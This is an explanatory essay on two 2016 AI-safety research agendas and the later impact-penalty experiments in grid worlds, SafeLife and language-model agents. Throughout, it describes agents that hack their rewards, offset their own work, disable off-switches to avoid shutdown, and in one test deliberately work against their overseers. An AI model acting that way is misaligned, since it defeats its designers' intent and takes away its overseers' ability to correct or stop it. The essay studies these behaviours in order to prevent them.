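# MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": how the two lists overlap and which led to more research

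## The two problem lists of 2016 and how they correspond

AI safety research tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. In 2016 the field was small, and much of its literature concerned machines that did not yet exist. That summer two groups published lists of technical problems that they thought machine-learning researchers could start working on.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (*Concrete Problems*), posted on 21 June 2016, lists five problems. Its six authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team; John Schulman of OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Google Brain's researchers led the work, according to OpenAI's notice from the same day, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). On 27 July the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had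 until then worked mainly on the mathematics of idealised reasoning, published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (the MIRI agenda), by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The MIRI agenda lists eight problems.

MIRI announced its research programme on 4 May, seven weeks before Concrete Problems came out, and the announcement already listed all eight problems, some under slightly different names. The MIRI agenda was therefore not a reply to Concrete Problems, even though it was published later.

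By MIRI's count, four of the eight problems in its agenda had a counterpart among the five in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The significance of that overlap depends on how similar two problems must be to count as the same, and on how independently the two groups had worked.

### Objectives, rewards and tasks

Both lists rest on the idea of an objective function, the formal quantity that a system is trained or built to maximise or minimise. Amodei gave examples in an interview (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). The objective is the share of words identified correctly for a speech recogniser, the share of pictures classified correctly for an image classifier, and the probability of winning for a program that plays Go. A computer can calculate each of these easily, and it is hard to score well on them without doing what the designer intended. A goal such as a tidy office is harder to specify, because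 any formula the designer writes down will leave out part of what they want.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to increase its total reward over time, which is its objective. Failures can do more harm in RL because the system's outputs change its surroundings. A robot may break something, for example, whereas a speech recogniser would print a wrong word. In the same interview, Amodei pointed to robotics, self-driving cars and the control of power in Google's data centres as areas where RL was already in use or on its way.

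Task-directed AI is MIRI's own term, and Concrete Problems has no equivalent. MIRI used it for a system that only carries out instructed tasks of bounded scope, in contrast to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, which would steer the world at large over the long term. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk Taylor gave that August, counts "cure cancer" and "build a million houses" as tasks. It excludes learning human values and then doing whatever humans would endorse on reflection, because that goal is too abstract to translate into particular things in the world. People would help such a system, to a moderate extent, by clarifying the goal and checking its plans. Taylor hoped that task-directed systems would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, after which researchers could work on more ambitious designs under less time pressure.

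The choice of target explains a good deal about MIRI's list. A task has a limited scope and an end point, so it makes sense to ask for a system that completes the task while changing little else, or one that stops once the task is done well enough. Neither request would mean much for a machine meant to improve the world indefinitely.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei came to AI safety from speech recognition. In the interview, with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he described systems that performed very well on clean recordings of American speakers but very badly on accents or background noise. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He found earlier work on such failures scattered across largely unrelated literatures, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. Concrete Problems was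 meant to bring that work together and set out what researchers should do next.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They sort their five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrate each with an imaginary cleaning robot.

Sometimes the objective function is wrong. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and breaking the vase would be a negative side effect. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that meets the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

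In other cases the right objective exists but is impractical to consult for every decision. A robot that asked its owner about every stray object would never throw away the wrong thing, but it would ask too many questions to be useful. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from only a few such consultations.

The remaining problems arise in learning, even when the objective is sound. A cleaning robot has to try unfamiliar things to find better ways of cleaning. Safe exploration means doing this without causing harm, such as by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the situations it meets in use. For example, a robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on a factory floor may do damage with them in an office.

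"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that these groups overlap. A person who spent hours inspecting the robot's work would notice the broken vase and the dirt under the rug, but a quick glance at the floor would catch neither. Limited oversight therefore makes side effects and reward hacking worse, and Amodei and colleagues hoped that progress on scalable oversight might reduce both.

### MIRI's eight

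MIRI started from a different question. Its existing research programme took no position on when human-level AI would arrive or on what it would look like inside. Given the recent successes of deep learning, MIRI now proposed to ask what would follow if techniques similar in character to those of 2016 turned out to be enough. The eight problems, in the order of the July paper and with examples from MIRI's own documents, are these:

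1. Inductive ambiguity identification: noticing that the training data leave the right answer to a new case undetermined, and asking, as a tank detector should when every tank in its training pictures stood under a cloudy sky and it meets one in sunshine.
2. Robust human imitation: getting a system to do what a capable person would do in a difficult job, such as engineering a new type of jet engine.
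3. Informed oversight: getting a system that writes stories to report on them in a way that lets a human judge spot plagiarism.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: getting a system to put a sandwich in the room, when fooling the camera and the person watching would earn the same score.
5. Conservative concepts: getting a system that has studied a hundred burritos to make more ordinary burritos, and no absurdly small ones that are cheaper to produce.
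6. Impact measures: finding a formula that would keep a house-building system from stripping the neighbours' houses for materials.
7. Mild optimization: having a system that must make 1,000 paperclips stop when it has very probably made them, without spending every available resource on making certain.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's incentive to do things that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or preventing its own shutdown.

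Taylor and colleagues organise their eight topics around two approaches, whose names come from MIRI's earlier agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Value specification is research that makes it easier to write down the goals people have. Error tolerance is research on systems that stay safe even when their goals are written down imperfectly. Taylor and colleagues don't assign each topic to one approach. They write that some belong to one, some to the other and some to both, and that the line is blurry because protection against fallible programmers is itself something people value.

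MIRI tried other arrangements within weeks. Its blog post of 27 July, *New paper*, splits the list by how much freedom the system keeps. Work on the first three problems would make the system safer by involving people in its decisions, and the other five are for situations in which nobody can watch it. The post uses its own household robot as an example, a cook that finds the fridge nearly empty in a home with a cat. Ambiguity identification would have the robot ask whether cats are food, while conservative concepts would have it assume that they are not.

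The two lists group problems differently. Amodei and colleagues group them by where in the process a fault enters, while MIRI groups them by whether a researcher might try to prevent faults in the objective or survive them. A wrong objective function, which is a single category in Concrete Problems, therefore falls under both of MIRI's headings. MIRI has no separate heading for faults that arise while a system is still learning.

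### What each group wanted from a solution

The two groups differed more in their aims than in their subject matter. Amodei and colleagues describe their focus as "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems", and expect that work to be useful against a broad range of risks, near and distant. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore proposes experiments that researchers could run immediately. One tests whether a system that has to move a block in a toy world can learn to avoid vases without being told to, when the vases are arranged differently in every episode.

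Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky on machines more intelligent than people and found them thought-provoking. In an interview that Conn recorded, he told Baum that their scenarios looked to him like the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as they would appear in an extremely powerful system. He called his disagreement with that camp tactical. He wanted researchers to be able to suspect a fault, test for it, learn that they were partly right, and try again.

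MIRI wanted solutions that would keep working in more capable systems, which no experiment on a present-day system can establish by itself. According to Taylor and colleagues, a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system has not discovered some fact or cannot come up with some strategy, since a more capable system would do so. They give the example of a program trained to maximise its score in a video game. A weak program will play more or less as intended, but a stronger one may find a glitch that yields enormous scores, exploit it, and ignore everything the programmers cared about, making it worse at the real task. They wanted correspondingly strict guarantees, such as no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. They also ruled out methods that work in theory but take too many resources in practice.

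*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a workshop on 6 August, lists three assumptions behind the agenda. The first is that future AI systems might be substantially similar to the machine learning systems of 2016. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, might arrive within 20 years. The third is that research on building task-directed AI is useful and tractable. In the written version of the talk, Taylor was not confident that all three were true, but considered them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. Taylor thought that readers who expected artificial general intelligence to take longer could still accept the agenda, because the scenarios in which it arrived soon were the urgent ones.

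The two lists had some aims in common. Olah called the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" minor issues for the systems of 2016 but important ones for later systems, so that list was also written with future systems in mind. In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) gave several reasons for its new agenda, including the chance to draw machine-learning researchers into alignment work. ("Alignment" means making a system's behaviour agree with what its operators intend.) Still, the two standards can lead to opposite judgements of the same result. Suppose a robot learns to steer around vases in a thousand simulated rooms. Amodei and colleagues would consider that a good first step. For Taylor and colleagues, it would show little until someone could explain why the robot should still avoid vases once it became much more capable.

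### The chart that MIRI published

With the July paper, MIRI also published a chart showing how three agendas correspond: its own from 2014, the new one, and Concrete Problems. In the chart, "=" marks different names for the same concept, and "~" marks a similarity, which MIRI warned was sometimes very rough. The table below keeps MIRI's headings and signs but leaves out a few topics in logic and decision theory found only in the 2014 agenda.

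| MIRI's heading | 2014 agenda | MIRI agenda (2016) | Concrete Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | realistic world-models | ~ generalizable environmental goals | ~ avoiding reward hacking |
| Error tolerance | ambiguity identification | = inductive ambiguity identification | ~ robustness to distributional change |
| Error tolerance | domesticity | = impact measures | ~ avoiding negative side effects |
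| Error tolerance | | informed oversight | ~ scalable oversight |
| Error tolerance | | robust human imitation | |
| Error tolerance | | conservative concepts | |
| Error tolerance | | mild optimization | |
| Error tolerance | | averting instrumental incentives | |
| Error tolerance | | | safe exploration |

Both equals signs join one MIRI document to another. The four links between the MIRI agenda and Concrete Problems are all marked "~". Four of MIRI's problems, including mild optimization, have no counterpart, and neither does safe exploration from Concrete Problems.

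Reward hacking and environmental goals are the least obvious pair, since the first is a way of cheating and the second is a kind of goal. MIRI reasoned that a system can cheat its reward only because the reward depends on what its sensors report. If the goal concerned the state of the world itself, the system would gain nothing by faking a sensor reading. Taylor and colleagues even suggest that the entire reward hacking problem comes from failing to specify suitable environmental goals.

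The chart is one of several possible readings, and MIRI's own readings were inconsistent. The July paper gives ambiguity identification as an example of value specification, but the chart puts it under error tolerance and drops value specification as a heading. Taylor's August talk presents the eight research directions as possible responses to six problems. One of these problems is negative side effects, and the talk lists impact measures, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives under it. On that reading, mild optimization does have a counterpart in Concrete Problems, which it shares with the other two directions.

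Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), who wrote neither list, grouped the problems differently in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which sorted problems from nine agendas and bodies of work, including these two, into clusters. The review put side effects and reward hacking under value specification, and distributional shift and safe exploration under safe learning. It put informed oversight in a cluster on intelligibility, with work at Berkeley on AI decisions that people can understand. Scalable oversight does not appear in any of the clusters. Of the four links in MIRI's chart, the review therefore does not reproduce the one between informed and scalable oversight, at least at this level of description.

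### Three senses in which the lists converge

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that two papers describe the same failure, that they pose the same technical challenge (so solving it for one would solve it for the other), and that they propose the same remedy. Any of these can be true without the others.

The two papers agree most widely about failures. The broken vase in "Concrete Problems" and the dismantled neighbouring house in MIRI's paper are both damage to something the instructions didn't mention. The robot that closes its eyes in "Concrete Problems" resembles the system in MIRI's paper that props a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and sets a rock of the right weight on the scale.

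Shared technical challenges are rarer. The clearest case is distributional shift and ambiguity identification. Taylor and colleagues write that their framing differs slightly but "the underlying technical challenge is the same", which is a stronger claim than the "~" in their organisation's chart. They don't say this about oversight. Concrete Problems is concerned with feedback that is impractical to give often, whereas MIRI is concerned with a system complex enough, and possibly deceptive enough, to mislead its judge. That difficulty would remain even with unlimited feedback.

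To limit side effects, both papers consider penalizing the system for how much it changes the world. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the penalties that Amodei and colleagues had suggested and noted that each had significant drawbacks, which Amodei and colleagues had themselves described. For reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues offer ten partial defences, including a cap on the total reward and deliberately planted weaknesses that raise an alarm when the system exploits one. MIRI's paper instead looks for a single fundamental change, which is to give the system a goal that refers to the world.

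The distinction also explains some of the gaps in the chart. Concrete Problems mostly lists failures to avoid, and some of its titles include the word "avoiding". Most of MIRI's titles name something to build, such as a measure, a concept or a milder kind of optimizer. Failures and remedies cannot be matched one to one, because a failure may have several remedies and a remedy may help with several failures. An empty cell does not mean that Amodei and colleagues had overlooked the danger that mild optimization addresses.

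### Were the two lists independent?

The two lists came from fairly different approaches, but the people behind them were not independent. Their overlap is therefore weaker evidence that the problems are real features of the subject, and not one school's preoccupations, than it would be if two groups with different training and aims had arrived at them separately. That would have been decent evidence. Taylor drew roughly that conclusion from the overlap in an August talk, saying that it adds confidence when "relatively independent approaches all arrive at similar conclusions."

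Paul Christiano is the clearest link between the two lists. He co-wrote Concrete Problems, and Taylor and colleagues thank him for seeding many of the initial ideas behind their own list. They say he strongly influenced the problems of informed oversight and robust human imitation, and they cite six of his essays, all from a blog about AI control. Amodei and colleagues say in a footnote that the main framework of their section on scalable oversight draws heavily on an informal essay by one of the co-authors, and they link to the same blog. The correspondence between informed oversight and scalable oversight therefore largely reflects Christiano's influence on both lists.

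MIRI's announcement of 4 May thanks Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for valuable discussion, so, counting Christiano, four of Concrete Problems' six authors had talked with MIRI about its list before either paper was out. By July the acknowledgments also credited Amodei and Olah, to a lesser extent than Christiano, with seeding ideas. MIRI influenced Concrete Problems too. The paper thanks Jessica Taylor, among others, for discussions and comments, cites MIRI's earlier work, and remarks that MIRI had studied a few of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". Amodei told Baum that he had known Yudkowsky's writing for some time.

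The two papers also share sources. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been working for years on how to make an AI system limit its own impact. Amodei and colleagues cite his 2012 piece on the mathematics of reduced impact, and Taylor and colleagues discuss a later draft on the same theme that he wrote with Benjamin Levinstein. The side effects problem in one list and the impact measures problem in the other therefore both draw on his work. Two more of his papers, on switching a system's goals safely and on how a system should learn values, appear in both bibliographies. Taylor and colleagues thank him for discussions, and by August MIRI counted him among the people it expected to make progress on the new agenda.

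These links were open and proper, since researchers in a small field read each other's work and talk, but they make the overlap weak evidence that two groups found the same problems separately. In a note for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with an interest in the subject, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the Concrete Problems authors as friends and technical advisors. Later surveys do not provide the missing independent evidence. Mallah (2017) acknowledges that the map of the field drawn up for the Future of Life Institute borrows heavily from both lists, and Taylor, Critch, Christiano and Armstrong gave feedback on it.

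However the ideas reached them, the two groups chose problems by different tests. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists problems that researchers could study in the systems of 2016, while MIRI's agenda lists problems that MIRI expected to matter in far more capable systems. A problem on both lists met both tests, which is some reason to think that experiments on it would still be useful if AI advanced quickly.

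Distributional shift is probably the best candidate for separate discovery. Amodei had encountered it in speech recognition, and Concrete Problems draws heavily on statistics and econometrics, where the question has a long history, to discuss it. MIRI took its version from the 2014 agenda, where the concern was that a machine that was learning human values would face cases its training had left open. The two versions do seem to have separate origins, and Taylor and colleagues claimed a closer match for this pair than for any other.

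## Side effects and impact measures

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want. An impact measure is a formula for how much a system changes the world, and a designer can subtract the result from the system's reward as a penalty. MIRI's chart pairs side effects with impact measures, but the problems on the two lists are different.

Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective function covering one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so a system that maximises it may do a great deal of damage for a tiny advantage at its task. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot may still short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance. The designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".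 Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general solution because side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture). They also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

Taylor and colleagues at MIRI add that the penalty should count unintended damage but ignore the benefits a task is meant to bring. In their example, a system builds a house for a homeless family. Stripping the neighbours' houses would be a large, unintended effect. The improvement in the family's economic position after they move in would also be a large effect, but it is the reason for building the house. The experiment that Amodei and colleagues suggested, with a block and some vases, would hardly test this distinction, because the block's arrival has no further effects.

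### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for each step. The direct path takes 4 steps but breaks a vase, and the way round takes 6. The robot scores 6 points on the direct path and 4 on the way round, so it breaks the vase. A penalty for breaking the vase changes that choice only if it is larger than 2 points.

This assumes that the designer thought of vases. A general impact measure has to work without that knowledge, so it will also count changes that the task requires, such as the box's new position. Let λ be the penalty for each unit of impact, and let a broken vase count as one unit. The robot's totals are then:

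| | Through the vase | Round the vase | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Delivered box counts as 1 unit | 6 − 2λ | 4 − λ | 0 |
| Delivered box counts as 2 units | 6 − 3λ | 4 − 2λ | 0 |

If the delivered box counts as one unit of impact, the robot goes around the vase when λ is between 2 and 4 and does nothing when λ is above 4. If the box counts as two units, no value of λ makes the robot deliver the box without breaking the vase. It breaks the vase when λ is below 2 and does nothing when λ is above 2.

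Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, described this danger in general terms. A designer might start with a penalty so heavy that the system does nothing, then reduce it until the system begins to work. They warned that the designer could take a million steps with no effect, and the next step could skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. They also required an upper limit on the task reward, because without one a system could accept any penalty in exchange for a large enough reward.

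### The early proposals and their faults

The simplest impact measure is the distance between the present state of the world and its state when the robot started. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the robot would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future in which it does nothing, so that changes that would have happened anyway don't count. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing instead with a policy known to be safe but not very good at the task.

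Both versions depend on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan, for example, can be described as a constant object or as one that is always changing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses having a system learn the penalty from many different tasks, so that what a painting robot learned about furniture would carry over to a cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes penalising a system for having too much potential influence over its surroundings. For example, a cleaning robot should preferably leave its bucket of water outside a room of delicate electronics, even if it has no plan to pour any. Information theory offers a measure of this potential called empowerment, which is the maximum possible mutual information between a system's future actions and the future state of its surroundings. This is roughly the number of bits the system could convey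 to its surroundings through its choice of actions.

The trouble is that empowerment measures precision of control rather than the size of the effect. A choice between pressing a button and leaving it alone carries at most one bit, whether the button cuts the power to a million homes or switches off a desk lamp. If somebody in the room writes down everything the robot does, the robot's empowerment is at its maximum, although the notes harm nobody. A penalty on empowerment could also give the robot a reason to smash a vase now, since that removes its option of smashing the vase later.

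Armstrong and Levinstein compared the actual world with the world in which the AI had never come on. They imagined sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, so that "the AI is on" (X) and "the AI is off" (¬X) both have some probability. The designer then picks a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination V of their values defines one kind of world, and the penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any of them:

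R = max over V of | P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X) |

MIRI's summary of the draft mentions "a few key features", but the published paper calls for millions if not billions of variables. The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. The hope is that no plan for taking over the world could leave all of them undisturbed. Using probabilities also deals with small actions that happen to have large effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings an election. Armstrong and Levinstein did not want to count this as high impact, since the election was so close that many minor events could have swung it.

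### Sparing the intended effects

Taylor and colleagues objected that this penalty can't separate the consequences people want from those they don't. Living in a new house for years affects a family's careers and the local economy, and the penalty would count all of those effects. The system might therefore score better by building the house and then keeping the family out. They expected the problem to be worse for goals as large as curing cancer.

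Armstrong and Levinstein had noticed a related difficulty: a low-impact AI might be unable to do anything useful, because even the news that it had done something might affect economic policy or the development of AI. They proposed exempting particular effects from the penalty. One scheme exempts the content of the AI's message to its operators. This scheme closes off other routes of influence, but the message itself can still be dangerous.

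A second scheme uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical coordinate, and each assumes that the other is off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so giving the right coordinate would have hardly any impact. In fact both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. If the two AIs were robots that could see each other working, their behaviour would become undefined, because each would have to act on an assumption it could see was false.

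MIRI's own idea was to penalize only the effects that don't follow causally from achieving the goal. The family's better life would be exempt because it results from having the finished house, while the damage next door would count because it results from the way the system built it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this rule doesn't perfectly separate acceptable effects from unwanted ones. It would exempt a later collapse caused by bad design, since that follows from the house being finished, and it would penalize spending money on materials, which is acceptable. They suggested that the system ask its operator about such cases. They offered the idea as a direction for research, without a formula.

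### Baselines that create new harm

The first experiments came from DeepMind, Google's AI company. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues divided an impact penalty into two parts. The baseline is the state that the penalty compares the actual world with, and the deviation measure is the formula for the difference. They built small grid worlds to show that a poor choice of either part can make a system behave worse.

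One test world is a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent (the learning system) only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as a deviation because eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

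In another environment, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects its 50 points, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and it is the same fault as locking the family out of its house.

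*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both faults, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in a later version of their paper. At each step, the penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent incurs no further penalty and gains nothing by putting it back. This "stepwise" baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the two futures must be simulated far enough ahead for the comparison to include the breakage.

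For the deviation measure, earlier work had asked whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible act then receives the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(s; x) express how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and each step of the journey reduces it by a fixed factor. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline state and N the number of possible states, the penalty is:

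d(s; s′) = (1/N) × the sum over all x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Krakovna and colleagues averaged results over 20 runs and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one. In a world where the quickest route pushes a box irretrievably into a corner, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and an agent with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability, the agent scored 0 using the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 using the stepwise baseline. In the vase world, the agent scored 0.98 with no penalty and 0 with the standard form of relative reachability using the do-nothing baseline.

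In two of the three worlds, then, the agent was fairly safe until it was given a badly designed penalty. The good results also depended on favorable conditions. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights in each world and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which a real designer would not have. Their method also needed a perfect simulator and a calculation for every pair of states, which they considered intractable for anything more complex than a grid world.

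### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that needs the vase. A system that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

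The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the reward R for the task. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most future reward the agent could expect under that goal if it took action a in state s, with distant rewards counting for less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

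Scale(s) = the sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and breaking a vase would reduce one of them to 6. The penalty is 4 and the scale is 20, so the agent loses 0.2λ.

The absolute value bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalised for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind when they penalised gains. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

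Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The full version of AUP passed all five tests. With the starting-state baseline it blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With the do-nothing baseline it put the vase back, and when it counted only losses it disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability in its original form failed the vase and off-switch tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The improvement therefore seems to come more from those two design choices than from the change from states to goals.

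None of the auxiliary goals involved crates or people, yet as few as five random ones prevented the side effect in the crate world. Turner and colleagues took this as support for their view that the ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with the ability to achieve others. It also seemed to them that a designer could lower λ until the agent became useful, which Armstrong and Levinstein considered unsafe. In these worlds, the agent never reached the goal if λ was above 1, but a designer would not know the upper limit for a real environment. The full version also relied on a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

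### SafeLife

These worlds had dozens of states and usually one thing to break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn no points and break easily. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and 0 is perfect. Wainwright and Eckersley warned against using this score in training, because an agent trained on it would learn the test without solving the general problem.

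They tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On the building task in a static world, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42. On the removal task in a world where cells also appeared at random, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the randomly growing yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour in 2016.

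*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. Computing 30 random goals was no longer practical, so they used one. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, and most of its remaining training on the task, with the penalty in place. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

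| SafeLife task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, static world, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing, static world | about 75% | about the same |
| Building, static world, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with random growth | 39% | 111% |

AUP's result on random growth is the most impressive, since an agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there. On two of the static tasks, the starting-state penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training, in sets of eight. When they increased the number of levels, side effects tended to increase, although agents with AUP still caused fewer than an agent without a penalty. They also noted that AUP only restrains what the agent has learned to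 do, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

### Which effects should count

These experiments made impact penalties easier to compute, but they helped less with MIRI's problem of distinguishing intended from unintended effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that this problem was still unsolved. The stepwise baseline stops the agent from undoing its work, but people sometimes want it to do so. They repeat an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door and gives it no reward for closing the door behind it.

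*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna, Orseau and others, instead proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. The agent may undo anything, but it keeps earning reward for states in which the task is complete, so that it has a reason not to undo the task. Lindner and colleagues objected that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

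Lindner and colleagues suggested letting the agent undo anything except the causal consequences of reaching its goal. This is very close to what Taylor and colleagues had proposed five years earlier, and Lindner and colleagues also left it as future work. *Conservative Agency*, *SafeLife 1.0* and Lindner and colleagues' paper all cite Concrete Problems but not the MIRI agenda. MIRI may still have had a part in the research, since Lindner and colleagues draw repeatedly on Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, in which Armstrong gives MIRI as one of his two affiliations.

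The size of an effect is also a poor guide to how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of the waste it releases. The controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the plant shuts down if λ is high and can still release toxic waste if it is low. A designer could weight the penalty by how harmful each substance is, but that requires listing what matters, which impact measures were meant to avoid.

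Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car that stops steering on a highway will probably crash, so any baseline built on inaction includes a crash as a normal outcome. Lindner and colleagues wrote that designers would have to solve this problem before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

### From grid worlds to language-model agents

An agent built on a language model, such as one that edits software, works in an environment too large for anyone to calculate how well it could pursue a set of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP by replacing that calculation with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple automatic checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for a cautious default, such as deferring to somebody else.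 The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

Their method also sets λ automatically. The user chooses an acceptable rate of bad outcomes, α, and after every action the system updates the penalty weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here η is the step size and the loss runs from 0 for a safe outcome to 1 for a bad one. If α is 5%, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.95η and each safe one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe outcomes cancel out one bad one. Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-editing tasks, with a strong agent that deliberately worked against its weaker overseers. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that records ethical violations. In both, the rate of bad outcomes came close to the target.

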